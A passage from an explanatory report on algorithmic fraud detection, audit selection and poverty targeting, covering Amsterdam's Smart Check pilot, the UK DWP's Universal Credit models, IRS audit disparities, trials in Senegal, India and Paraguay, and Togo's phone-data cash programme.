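The people the model would score opposed it. In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to its criticism, the city used fewer inputs and excluded age. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later described the council's contribution as "valuable input" and mentioned that the algorithm was discontinued, but not that the council had asked for this.

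The Participation Council could advise but not veto. Elected members of the city council, who might have stopped the project, learned of it only in March 2023, when officials had planned to start the pilot. By then technical reviewers had assessed whether the model met the city's chosen standard, but no elected body had debated whether the city should score applicants at all.

### The live pilot

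Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. During the pilot, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model flagged more people for investigation than before, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants to be. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

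There were probably too many flags because the unrepresentative training data pushed scores up, which made the cut-off of 0.56 too low. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. Nobody has established why the direction of the bias changed.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. It relied on how nationality, the 15 inputs and the label were related in old cases, and those relationships may have been different among new applicants. But overcorrection is a poor explanation for the change by gender, because the city had not corrected the bias against men, which remained after the reweighting.

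Chance may also have contributed to the difference between women and men. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, which is close to the shares in the table of Amsterdam's results. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The margin of error on that gap would be larger, at about 3.6 points. The pilot would have needed about 2,000 men and 2,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

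The investigators may also have contributed to the disparity. A flag counts as wrongful if they find nothing to justify it, and they may clear some applicants more readily than others. The pilot's wrongful flags fell disproportionately on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' had. If investigators tend to clear people in these groups more readily, the same pattern would appear whether caseworkers or the model selected them. A blind second review of some files would have tested this.

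### Whether the pilot failed

Critics saw the pilot as confirmation that the project should never have started. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea", because past data cannot justify suspicion of a particular person. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Bodaar, who had helped develop the system, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

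The pilot can also be read as a successful test. It exposed two faults that earlier tests had missed, and the city stopped after 1,600 applications. Australia, by contrast, continued Robodebt for years after its own evidence weighed against the scheme. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in roughly 5,000 to 6,000 applications, enough to show whether the gender gap was real. But he also acknowledged that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate, and every extra month would have exposed applicants to investigations based on its flags. The city could have collected the same evidence in another shadow run.

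The second reading fits the evidence better as a judgement on the pilot, though it does not answer de Zwart's objection to the model. Stopping the pilot also did not make the old process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on that bias several times. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, describes the safeguards in the human process: a second person checks every decision on an application, and staff do not ask about religion or origin. The second person may catch an unfair refusal but will not notice that the office investigates women more often than men, because seeing that requires counting investigations across the office.

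Amsterdam's shadow run found a large disparity before any applicant had suffered from it, but the live pilot then showed how much such a test can miss. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred, but that is true only of its full effects.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

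Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment, and the DWP recovers it from later payments. The DWP trained a model on past claims to find advance requests that might be fraudulent. The public first learned of the model from the department's annual accounts in July 2022, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop universal credit payments* (2022). The department was already trialling it and expected to use it soon to stop payments before they went out. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, confirmed this in a report the same month.

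The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) reports that the model scored each new claim, the department paused payment on the high-scoring ones, and an official reviewed them. The result of each review then went back into the training data. As in Rotterdam, this can create a feedback loop if the department mostly reviews claims that the model scores highly.

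A pause is a serious penalty for someone asking for an advance because they have no money. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, later told MPs that the department had stopped routinely suspending flagged claims after feedback from claimants and politicians. The department could have made this important improvement before launch. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that any suspension can be devastating, whether a person or a program triggers it.

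### The fairness analysis and the MPs' criticism

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee pressed the DWP for evidence that the model was fair. In *TM26*, a letter to the committee's chair, the department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, discussed what the department expected to publish about the effects on protected groups and vulnerable claimants (Schofield, 2023). The committee later asked for the latest fairness assessment, "in confidence if necessary". The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that Schofield said publishing too much could help fraudsters. He also said that the model was the only machine-learning system in live use, but that the department was working on others to detect undeclared partners, self-employment and savings. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that, at another hearing,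 officials admitted the department's AI was biased but said it was still at an early stage of learning.

The department carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024 and released it later that year after a freedom of information request. Iris Lim, a researcher at SOAS, University of London, notes that it found a "statistically significant" disparity in outcomes. The disparities concerned age, disability, marital status and nationality.

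A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone is unlikely to explain, but with enough claims even a tiny difference will be significant. To judge its size, readers need the rates for each group, which the department had removed. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the redactions hid even which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly. Keeping the model's inputs secret may make fraud harder, but it is difficult to see how a fraudster could benefit from knowing that the model wrongly flags, say, people over 50 too often.

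The DWP promised to repeat the analysis every quarter and to decide each time whether using the model was still "reasonable and proportionate". Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, called the department's approach "hurt first, fix later". She said the department had not assessed most of its automated processes for unfair effects on marginalised groups.

After a hearing in December 2025, the DWP told the committee by letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Staff had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk, so the saving was at most about £700 per rejected request. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes these as the first public figures on the model's impact. The department said its wider controls had prevented much more fraud, and estimated that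 advances fraud had fallen from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, so the real amount may not have fallen at all. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises the letter, the department has no formal random programme for measuring this kind of fraud.

### The live test of November 2026

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share of the referrals had been upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no rates. The word "directly" leaves open the possibility that a model selects a claim for an official, who then refers it.

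Less than a month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was running a limited live test of a model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. The department said staff would make all the decisions. The answer to Spencer may have been literally true, but it would have given most readers the wrong impression of how the department was using AI.

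The model is meant for Targeted Case Reviews, in which officials check whether someone already on Universal Credit is getting the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can uncover an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud. These reviews are part of a programme that the government expects to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31, so a faulty model could affect many people.

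A review can harm a claimant even if it ends well, whether a person or a model chose the claimant for review. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that the DWP repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

### Whether staff really decide

Both governments relied on the assurance that a person makes the final decision. Amsterdam's safeguards were more detailed. One investigator checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an official from a different department decided whether to pay. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

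The pilot increased the number of investigations despite these steps. If the investigator making the initial check had rejected most of the model's wrongful flags, the increase should have been small, unless the city counted that check as an investigation. In Michigan, the agency later reviewed fraud findings in which staff had taken part and reversed nearly half of them. These cases show that involving a person does not guarantee accuracy, but they don't isolate the effect of a machine's flag on a reviewer, because neither agency gave similar files to other reviewers without the flag.

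The DWP's 7,000 rejections are equally hard to interpret without the number of requests that staff reviewed. The rejection rate would be 70% if they reviewed 10,000 requests, but only 10% if they reviewed 70,000. At the lower rate, nine people would have gone through a review without being rejected for each request that staff rejected. Even a high rejection rate would not prove that the model was accurate, because reviewers who trust it too much would also reject most of what it flags. Lim adds that the department is badly short of staff. Officials with long queues have less time to check whether the model is wrong, and claimants wait longer for mistakes to be corrected.

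The assurance also leaves out the model's selection of claims for review, which determines who has to find bank statements, wait for money or receive an investigator at home. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake could clear innocent people only after the review had disturbed them, and would never see the incorrect claims that the model had passed over in another group.

To test its score, an agency needs to mix flagged claims with randomly chosen ones and hide from reviewers which are which. It can then also check whether reviewers are deferring to the flag, which they are if they reject flagged claims much more often when they can see the flag than when they cannot.

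### What makes a pilot a test

A live trial is a test only if its results can change what the agency does next. Otherwise the agency is quietly launching the system on a small scale and will expand it unless there is a scandal.

The agency has to publish its measure of success before it sees the results. In Amsterdam's data, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth, so a developer free to choose afterwards could have reported a bias in either direction. Amsterdam chose its measure in advance. Outsiders cannot check the DWP's result by any measure because its analysis is redacted.

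A live pilot also needs a comparison group, preferably created by assigning applications at random to the model or to caseworkers. Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers beforehand but seems to have lost the comparison during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The article published by the Pulitzer Center instead describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. That comparison would have been sound only if the person had not known the model's result.

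An agency should set a numerical pass mark before the pilot begins. It might require, for example, at least a fifth fewer investigations without finding fewer errors, and no group with a wrongful-flag rate more than 10% above another's. The pilot must include enough people to measure such differences. Amsterdam had two criteria, whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers, but the published accounts give no figure for either. Officials therefore had to argue about whether the results were bad enough, and the decision depended on what Groot Wassink felt able to defend.

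Somebody must also be able to stop the trial, preferably someone outside the team that built the model. Groot Wassink had that power and used it. The DWP reviews its own model each quarter, and Couling promised MPs that the department would set standards independent of the teams running such systems. Parliament could hold the department to those standards more easily if it could see the error rates for each group, which MPs have been requesting since before the current test began.

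## Who gets a tax audit: the US tax agency and field trials elsewhere

The DWP has no random programme for measuring fraud in Universal Credit advances, so nobody can tell how much of it the department's model misses. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has such a programme for income tax. It selects thousands of returns at random and examines them almost line by line. Researchers have used the results to work out whom the agency audits, whom it passes over, and how both would change if its models were designed to predict something else.

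Since the 1970s, the IRS has used statistical models to help choose which returns to audit. It audits about one return in 200. In roughly 70% of audits, it sends a letter asking for proof of a few items, and it generally disallows those items if the taxpayer doesn't answer by the deadline. It sends many of these letters before paying the taxpayer's refund, which it then holds until the case is closed.

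### A racial gap in data that do not record race

The IRS does not collect information on race. To compare Black taxpayers with everyone else, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the main filer was Black for each of some 148 million returns for 2014.

The method converts the share of Black people in the population to odds, then multiplies the odds by how much more common each proxy is among Black people than among others. Suppose the share is 12%, so the odds are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. If a taxpayer's surname is three times as common among Black people, the neighbourhood five times as common and the first name equally common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 5 × 1 ≈ 2.05, a probability of 67%. The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated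 within each racial group. That is probably untrue, but the results were much the same when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

They then calculated the gap in two ways, because they had only a probability that each taxpayer was Black. The first splits each return between the groups, so the taxpayer above counts as 0.67 of a Black filer and 0.33 of another filer. This mixes the groups and understates the gap. The second fits a straight line to tax audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 100% and compares the two ends. This overstates the gap, because distinctive names and neighbourhoods are also associated with low income and other factors that can themselves attract audits. The researchers confirmed the direction of both errors on 2.5 million taxpayers whom they matched to North Carolina voter records, which list self-reported race.

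The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio was 4.7 by the higher estimate.

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. The IRS audits claimants of every race more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but these two facts explain only about a fifth of the gap. Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. Among people who did not claim the credit, the gap was less than 0.2 percentage points.

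Prejudiced officials are unlikely to have caused the racial gap in audits, because a program chose about three-quarters of the audited claimants without human review, and race was not among its inputs. Differences in how much tax people owed do not explain the gap either, because Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had under-reported by similar amounts.

### How the target decides whom a model picks

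Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the purpose of that program, which is to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. Unpaid tax can also come from hidden income or false deductions, and a model built to find one kind of error will not pick the same people as a model built to find another. Suppose an agency can audit one of four taxpayers. Each expected amount in the table is the chance of an error multiplied by its likely size.

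| Taxpayer | Chance of any error | Expected overclaimed credit | Expected unpaid tax, all causes | Cost of tax audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent claiming the credit for a child who may live elsewhere | 60% | $2,400 | $2,400 | $25 |
| Plumber hiding enough income to seem eligible for the credit | 50% | $1,000 | $8,000 | $370 |
| Employee with careless deductions | 90% | $0 | $360 | $50 |
| Investor with complicated holdings | 30% | $0 | $18,000 | $2,000 |

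A model built to find any error selects the employee, one built to find the most unpaid dollars selects the investor, and one built to find overclaimed credits selects the parent. A model built to recover the most money per dollar spent also selects the parent, because that audit returns $96 per dollar and the investor's returns $9. Each model could predict its target perfectly, so testing accuracy would not reveal that the choice of target changes who is audited.

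The racial gap in audits among people who claim the credit depends on whether the model predicts overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax. In simulations on returns that the IRS had selected at random, a model that predicted overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at 2.6 times the rate of others, close to the agency's actual pattern. A model that predicted all unpaid tax selected Black claimants at about a quarter of the rate of others.

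Black and non-Black claimants tended to make different errors. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about children, and 27% of their returns wrongly included a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. Marriage rates may explain some of that difference, because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child.

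The choice of target does not explain the whole racial gap. Audits chosen with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits would still have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points among claimants, but the actual gap was nearly 2 points by the lower estimate. Some of the rest may come from poor predictions. The IRS uses birth records to check claims for children, and the father's name is missing from those records more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. The researchers found no evidence that the racial gap depended on whether a model looked for any overclaimed credit or for the largest amounts. That choice matters much more for how audits are distributed across income levels.

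### Fairness between people with different incomes

Economists distinguish two kinds of fairness in taxation. Horizontal equity means treating like cases alike, so that two people who under-report by the same amount face the same risk of an audit. The IRS did not achieve this between Black and other credit claimants. Vertical equity means varying treatment properly with income, and what counts as proper is partly a value judgement.

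*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) takes as a reasonable starting point that tax audits should become more common as income rises, because under-reporting does. In 2014, however, the US tax agency audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than anyone except people with incomes near $1 million. Budget cuts reduced audits most among the rich. For incomes of $1 million to $5 million, the audit rate fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

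The researchers trained several models on randomly selected returns and used each to choose 1.125 million taxpayers a year, the average number the IRS audited. One was a simple linear model like those the agency has used historically. Another was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. An "error" in the table means under-reporting by more than $200.

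| Model and target | Unpaid tax found | Tax audits finding no error | Cost of examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, any error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest, any error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, dollars unpaid | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest was much better than the linear model at finding people with errors, but it found half as much money. It selected mostly people with low and middle incomes and no one in the top fifth of earners, apparently because errors on simpler returns are easier to predict with confidence. When it was trained to predict the amount of unpaid tax instead, audits shifted towards high earners and the money found more than tripled.

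The change of target would also have increased the number of audited people who had made no error, from 39,000 to about 262,000. The larger group would have had higher incomes on average and could more easily have paid for help, but an agency that cares about needless audits has to count them.

Adjusting the model for fairness worked less well than changing its target. The researchers constrained the random forest trained to detect any error so that it met standard group fairness measures across income bands, and the money found fell to between $0.5 billion and $2.8 billion. Requiring each income band to have at least as high an audit rate as the band below it cost only $50 million. But the model still selected returns with small errors, so the total stayed at $3 billion.

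The result hardest to reconcile with vertical equity came from choosing tax audits by value for money. The researchers gave the models a budget of $125 million, rather than a fixed number of tax audits, and picked the returns with the highest yield per dollar of examiners' time. Nearly all the selected taxpayers had low incomes, because a tax audit in the top income band can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. On paper, this policy found $21.1 billion, twice as much as targeting unpaid dollars with a fixed number of tax audits, at a quarter of the cost.

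That figure is a weak argument for auditing the poor. It excludes the burden on taxpayers, who may wait months for a refund they need for rent. The low cost is also partly a policy choice, since the IRS audits most credit claimants by letter and treats silence as a failure to prove the claim, much as Michigan did with its questionnaires. Congress does not require the agency to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. In 2023, according to Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS announced plans to study whether it could check more business deductions by letter as well, which would make it cheaper to pursue other unpaid tax.

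### Tax audits picked by lot

Neither study would have been possible with ordinary tax audits alone, because these cover only returns that the IRS already suspects. The results of ordinary audits can also be poor labels. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75% of credit audits by letter ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable, nobody replied or the reply was inadequate. Such labels, like Robodebt's debts, partly reflect who failed to reply.

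The National Research Program avoids both problems. It picks returns at random, taking more from some groups than others, and weights each return so that the results represent all taxpayers. Examiners then check nearly the whole return. The two studies pooled 71,878 of these cases from 2010 to 2014, or about 14,400 a year. Earlier research found that examiners still overlook evasion by people with high incomes, so the true amount of unpaid tax in that group is probably larger than the figure used in either study.

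Such a programme is expensive per case but small overall. It accounted for about 2% of the returns the IRS audited for 2014. If each of the 14,400 cases took $1,000 of an examiner's time, an assumed figure, the total would be about $14 million a year. Black and colleagues estimate that examiners' time on tax audits cost about $125 million a year in the same period. The programme also burdens thousands of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

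American law in effect requires the IRS to randomly audit a minimum number of returns that claim the credit, because federal agencies have to measure improper payments. A benefit agency without such a duty has an obvious reason to limit random checks. They immediately take up investigators' time and prompt complaints from honest claimants, and they mostly produce information, which doesn't count towards a savings target.

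In some years Pakistan, unlike the United States, chose all its income tax audits at random. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used audits from those years to estimate what an audit recovers, what it costs and how it changes the tax a person pays later. Neither American study includes the effect on later tax. Including it could change who is chosen for audit, because an audit that recovers little may still lead someone to report honestly for years.

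### What happened when inspectors received the list

The American comparisons are simulations on returns that examiners had already checked. They assume staff would carry out every audit a model chose, and do it equally well. That assumption needs testing because many governments are adopting such tools. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports a survey in which, by the end of 2025, 80% of Commonwealth tax authorities had deployed AI-based processes or were close to doing so.

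**Senegal.** Tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual programme of tax audits of firms, and a risk score chose the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the tax audits chosen by the score. Those tax audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. (Another version of the paper gave 89%. The lower figure also appears in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, for which World Bank staff re-ran the analysis.)

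The International Growth Centre concludes that the main obstacle was implementation. That can explain the skipped cases, and inspectors may also have worked harder on firms they had picked themselves. But the researchers calculated that even a machine-learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion. They point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. For example, an inspector may know that a restaurant is always full, but the score is based only on its tax return.

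The Senegalese score was closer to a hand-written rule than a learned one. Officials had no reliable record of which firms evaded tax, so they based the formula on international practice. The trial is therefore weak evidence against learned scores, though it shows what an agency can expect when it has no good labels to learn from.

A second trial in Senegal had much better labels and the opposite result. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied property tax valuation in the capital, Dakar. They randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties to one of two methods. In half, officials judged each property's rental value, as they always had. In the other half, an algorithm predicted it from satellite images and features that officials had recorded. The researchers also tried a version that used only location and built area and needed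 no input from officials. They fitted the algorithms to 4,916 valuations by certified assessors and compared all three methods with assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

The algorithm reduced the average valuation error by 45% with the officials' input and by 56% without it. The input made the algorithm less accurate because officials had entered wrong details about some properties.

The trial also measured both kinds of equity. Under the officials' valuations, similar properties got very different tax bills depending on which official had visited. Owners of the cheapest fifth of properties would have paid 3.8% of the true rental value and owners of the most expensive fifth only 1.7%, although the tax code implied 4.4% and 8.6%. The algorithm that used no input from officials raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6%. Corruption does not seem to have caused the low valuations,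 since officials also undervalued expensive properties when they saw only photographs and had nothing to gain.

But the officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, whose owners can least afford an excessive bill. An average error rate would not show this difference. For a government that wants to avoid such bills, the researchers suggest having officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and using the algorithm for the rest.

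In India, some firms exist only on paper and issue false invoices that let real businesses pay less tax. *Who's bogus?* (2018), an early study using tax returns from Delhi, had no reliable data on whether firms that officials had never caught were genuine. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (2024), Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues trained a model on several years of returns from one Indian state and sent inspectors to the firms it flagged. The model was accurate in the field as well as in simulation, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations cancelled or the amount of tax recovered.

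The researchers could see this because they had randomly withheld some firms. Suppose that inspectors visit 100 flagged firms, find that 80 do not exist and cancel 60 registrations. If the department also cancels the registrations of 55 out of 100 similar firms that were withheld, the model has added only five cancellations. Barwahwala and colleagues blame selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures. A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest gain, but the model's accuracy suggested a large one.

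The most favourable results come from customs inspections in Paraguay. According to the International Growth Centre, a risk algorithm there raised the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% and reduced full inspections by around 70%. At those rates, for every 1,000 inspections under the old system, officials would have found 180 frauds and disturbed 820 honest importers. With the algorithm, they would make 300 inspections, find 219 frauds and disturb 81 honest importers.

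These figures leave out fraud in the shipments that officials let through. Customs officers also have an easier task than tax inspectors because they can open a container and compare the goods with the declaration. Together with the Dakar valuations, this suggests that algorithms help most where someone can establish the truth fairly easily and the agency acts on it.

### What a distributional check must contain

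A distributional check should begin with the objective, because two accurate models with different objectives can select different people for audit. The agency should calculate the results for at least one alternative target before choosing one. The figures from Elzayn and colleagues for claimants of the earned income tax credit illustrate this. Both rows assume the same total number of audits, and the costs are approximate, based on the study's averages for returns with and without substantial business income.

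| Target of the model | Tax audits per 1,000 Black claimants | Tax audits per 1,000 other claimants | Tax audits finding nothing unpaid | Average unpaid tax found | Examiner's cost per tax audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits | 28 | 11 | 11% | $5,952 | $33 |
| All unpaid tax | 5 | 17 | 10% | $10,164 | $345 |

If an agency published only its success rate, it would report 89% for one model and 90% for the other, and readers would not learn that the choice between them reverses the racial gap. With the broader target, the IRS would spend about $310 more per tax audit and find about $4,200 more. The change would still be hard to make immediately, because the IRS would need more examiners who understand business accounts or would have to audit fewer claimants.

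The groups should include income bands as well as legally protected characteristics, and combinations of these where samples are large enough. The racial gap in audit rates was widest among unmarried men who claimed children, at more than four percentage points. An agency that does not record a characteristic can estimate it from proxies, as the researchers did, as long as it keeps the estimates away from the people and programs that select cases.

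The table's error figures are incomplete. They include the share of tax audits that found nothing, but not whether those audits fell more heavily on one group, or how many people owed tax and were not caught. Only a random check sample can supply that last number. The money column should also include what taxpayers lose through delayed refunds, professional fees and time off work.

Finally, the agency should repeat the calculation for the cases staff complete and the money they collect. In Senegal, inspectors decided which tax audits to carry out, and their decisions changed who was investigated. Checking only the score's output would have missed that change.

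## Deciding who is poor enough: Togo's phone data and learned targeting

Tax agencies can start from the income reported on a tax return. Many governments that want to pay cash to poor households have no such record, because most people farm or work informally and no employer reports their wages. These governments predict how poor each household is and pay those they predict are poorest.

### The proxy means test

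The usual method is the proxy means test. Interviewers ask a few thousand households in detail what they eat, buy and grow to estimate each household's consumption. Statisticians then find easily checked traits that predict it, such as housing materials, schooling or owning a motorcycle. Officials record those traits for every applicant, a formula turns them into predicted consumption, and the programme pays a fixed sum to everyone below a cut-off, which usually depends on the budget. The formula's weights come from data, so the test is a learned rule, though often a short one. Colombia, Pakistan and Mexico have all used it.

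*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) cites research on nine African countries in which a basic version of the test missed 72% of poor people on average, while 37% of those it selected were not poor. Better prediction helps in some places. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) reports that in Indonesia, adding information about neighbouring districts to a machine-learning model cut the share of poor people missed from 28% to 20%. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because the Indonesian study counted the poorest 40% as poor, and a group that large is easier to find.

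### How Novissi chose whom to pay

Togo launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The country had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded them. The government did have a recent voter register that listed people's occupations and home areas. In the first phase, it paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, through their mobile phones. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20.

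The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, with money from the non-profit GiveDirectly and help from a group of researchers. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method:

1. The researchers used wealth estimates based on satellite images to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The government limited the programme to the poorest 100.
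2. In September 2020, interviewers telephoned people who seemed to live in those cantons and asked about their households and possessions. This produced 8,915 usable interviews.
3. A proxy means test turned each person's answers into predicted consumption, which served as the label.
4. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile payments, but not what people had said. The researchers calculated up to about 1,000 measures for each subscriber, such as how many people they called and which phone masts they used.
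5. A program learned to predict the label from these measures, using a sequence of decision trees as Rotterdam's model did, and then scored every subscriber.
6. People registered by phone, and the programme paid those with the lowest scores. It had enough money for 29% of registrants.

The label was itself a prediction of consumption, because asking people about their consumption takes hours. The researchers instead used a formula with 12 traits, which explained 48% of the variation in consumption in an earlier national survey. Even a phone model that reproduced the label perfectly would often have misjudged who was poor. The actual model's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the label, compared with 0.35 for a version that used only the places people called from. Most of the information about poverty in the phone records was therefore about where someone lived.

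### Exclusion errors and fairness checks

Aiken and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing the poorest 29% and calculated how many of the truly poorest 29% each would miss. They did this for the rural programme, using the label as the true measure of poverty, and for a hypothetical national programme, using measured consumption from the earlier survey.

| Way of choosing recipients | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national programme |
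|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test using a full registry | Not tested | 37% |

Out of 1,000 rural subscribers, 290 are among the poorest. The phone model would have selected 136 of them, compared with 113 for prefecture targeting and 87 for a lottery. That is a real gain for a programme that had to start within weeks, but the model would still have missed more than half of the poorest. Each method pays 290 people, the same number as in the target group, so 53% of those paid under the phone model would also have been outside that group. Few of them were well off, since about three-quarters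 of the people surveyed were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day.

Novissi's first rule was worse than a lottery at identifying the poorest people, but it was meant to help city workers who had lost their income, so this doesn't make it a failure. Nationally, paying farm workers, the poorest occupational group, worked about as well as choosing recipients by analysing 1,000 measures of phone use. That result matters more to anyone planning a permanent programme, and a hand-written rule based on occupation is easy to explain.

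The registry figure is a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested that formula on the same survey, and such formulas lose accuracy as they age. Phone models also lose accuracy with age. When the model and records were about 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by five to seven percentage points, nearly as much as the phone model had gained over geographic targeting. The comparison for the rural programme has another weakness, because the label included the prefecture. This helped prefecture targeting and probably also helped the phone model, which depended heavily on location.

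The researchers checked fairness across gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They compared the share of each group that a method would pay with the share that was actually among the poorest 29%, and checked whether the model consistently ranked some groups as richer than they were. No method was perfectly even, but the phone model did not systematically exclude women or any ethnic group. Geographic targeting produced the largest gaps.

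These checks included only the 4,171 of 6,171 households in the national survey whose heads had phone numbers that matched the companies' records, so they left out the people most likely to lose out.

### People the model never scored

In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19. A woman could register by putting her own SIM card into someone else's phone, but a new card had no history to score. About 27% of the SIM cards that people registered had no usable records. Households that gave no phone number in the survey consumed $1.75 a day per person, compared with $2.56 for the others. Some households that gave no number may have had a phone, but the difference suggests that a phone-based programme misses poorer people before the model runs.

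Other people dropped out at registration. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, and it took them four attempts on average. Among survey respondents who had a voter card and had registered, the model picked out 61% of the poorest, which is better than its 47% for the whole survey. If the poorest voters signed up at the same rates as everyone else, the programme reached

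0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61 ≈ 18%

of them, or about 13% after allowing for SIM cards without records. A perfect model would have raised the 18% only to 29%. If twice as many people had tried to sign up, and the government had found the money to pay the same share of them, the existing model would have reached 35%.

A distributional check for a programme like this should therefore start with the whole eligible population, including people without phones, and count how many the programme loses at each step. Interviewers would have to visit a random sample of homes, since a telephone survey cannot reach people without phones. The Togo researchers had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but the pandemic forced them to postpone it.

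### Two rules side by side

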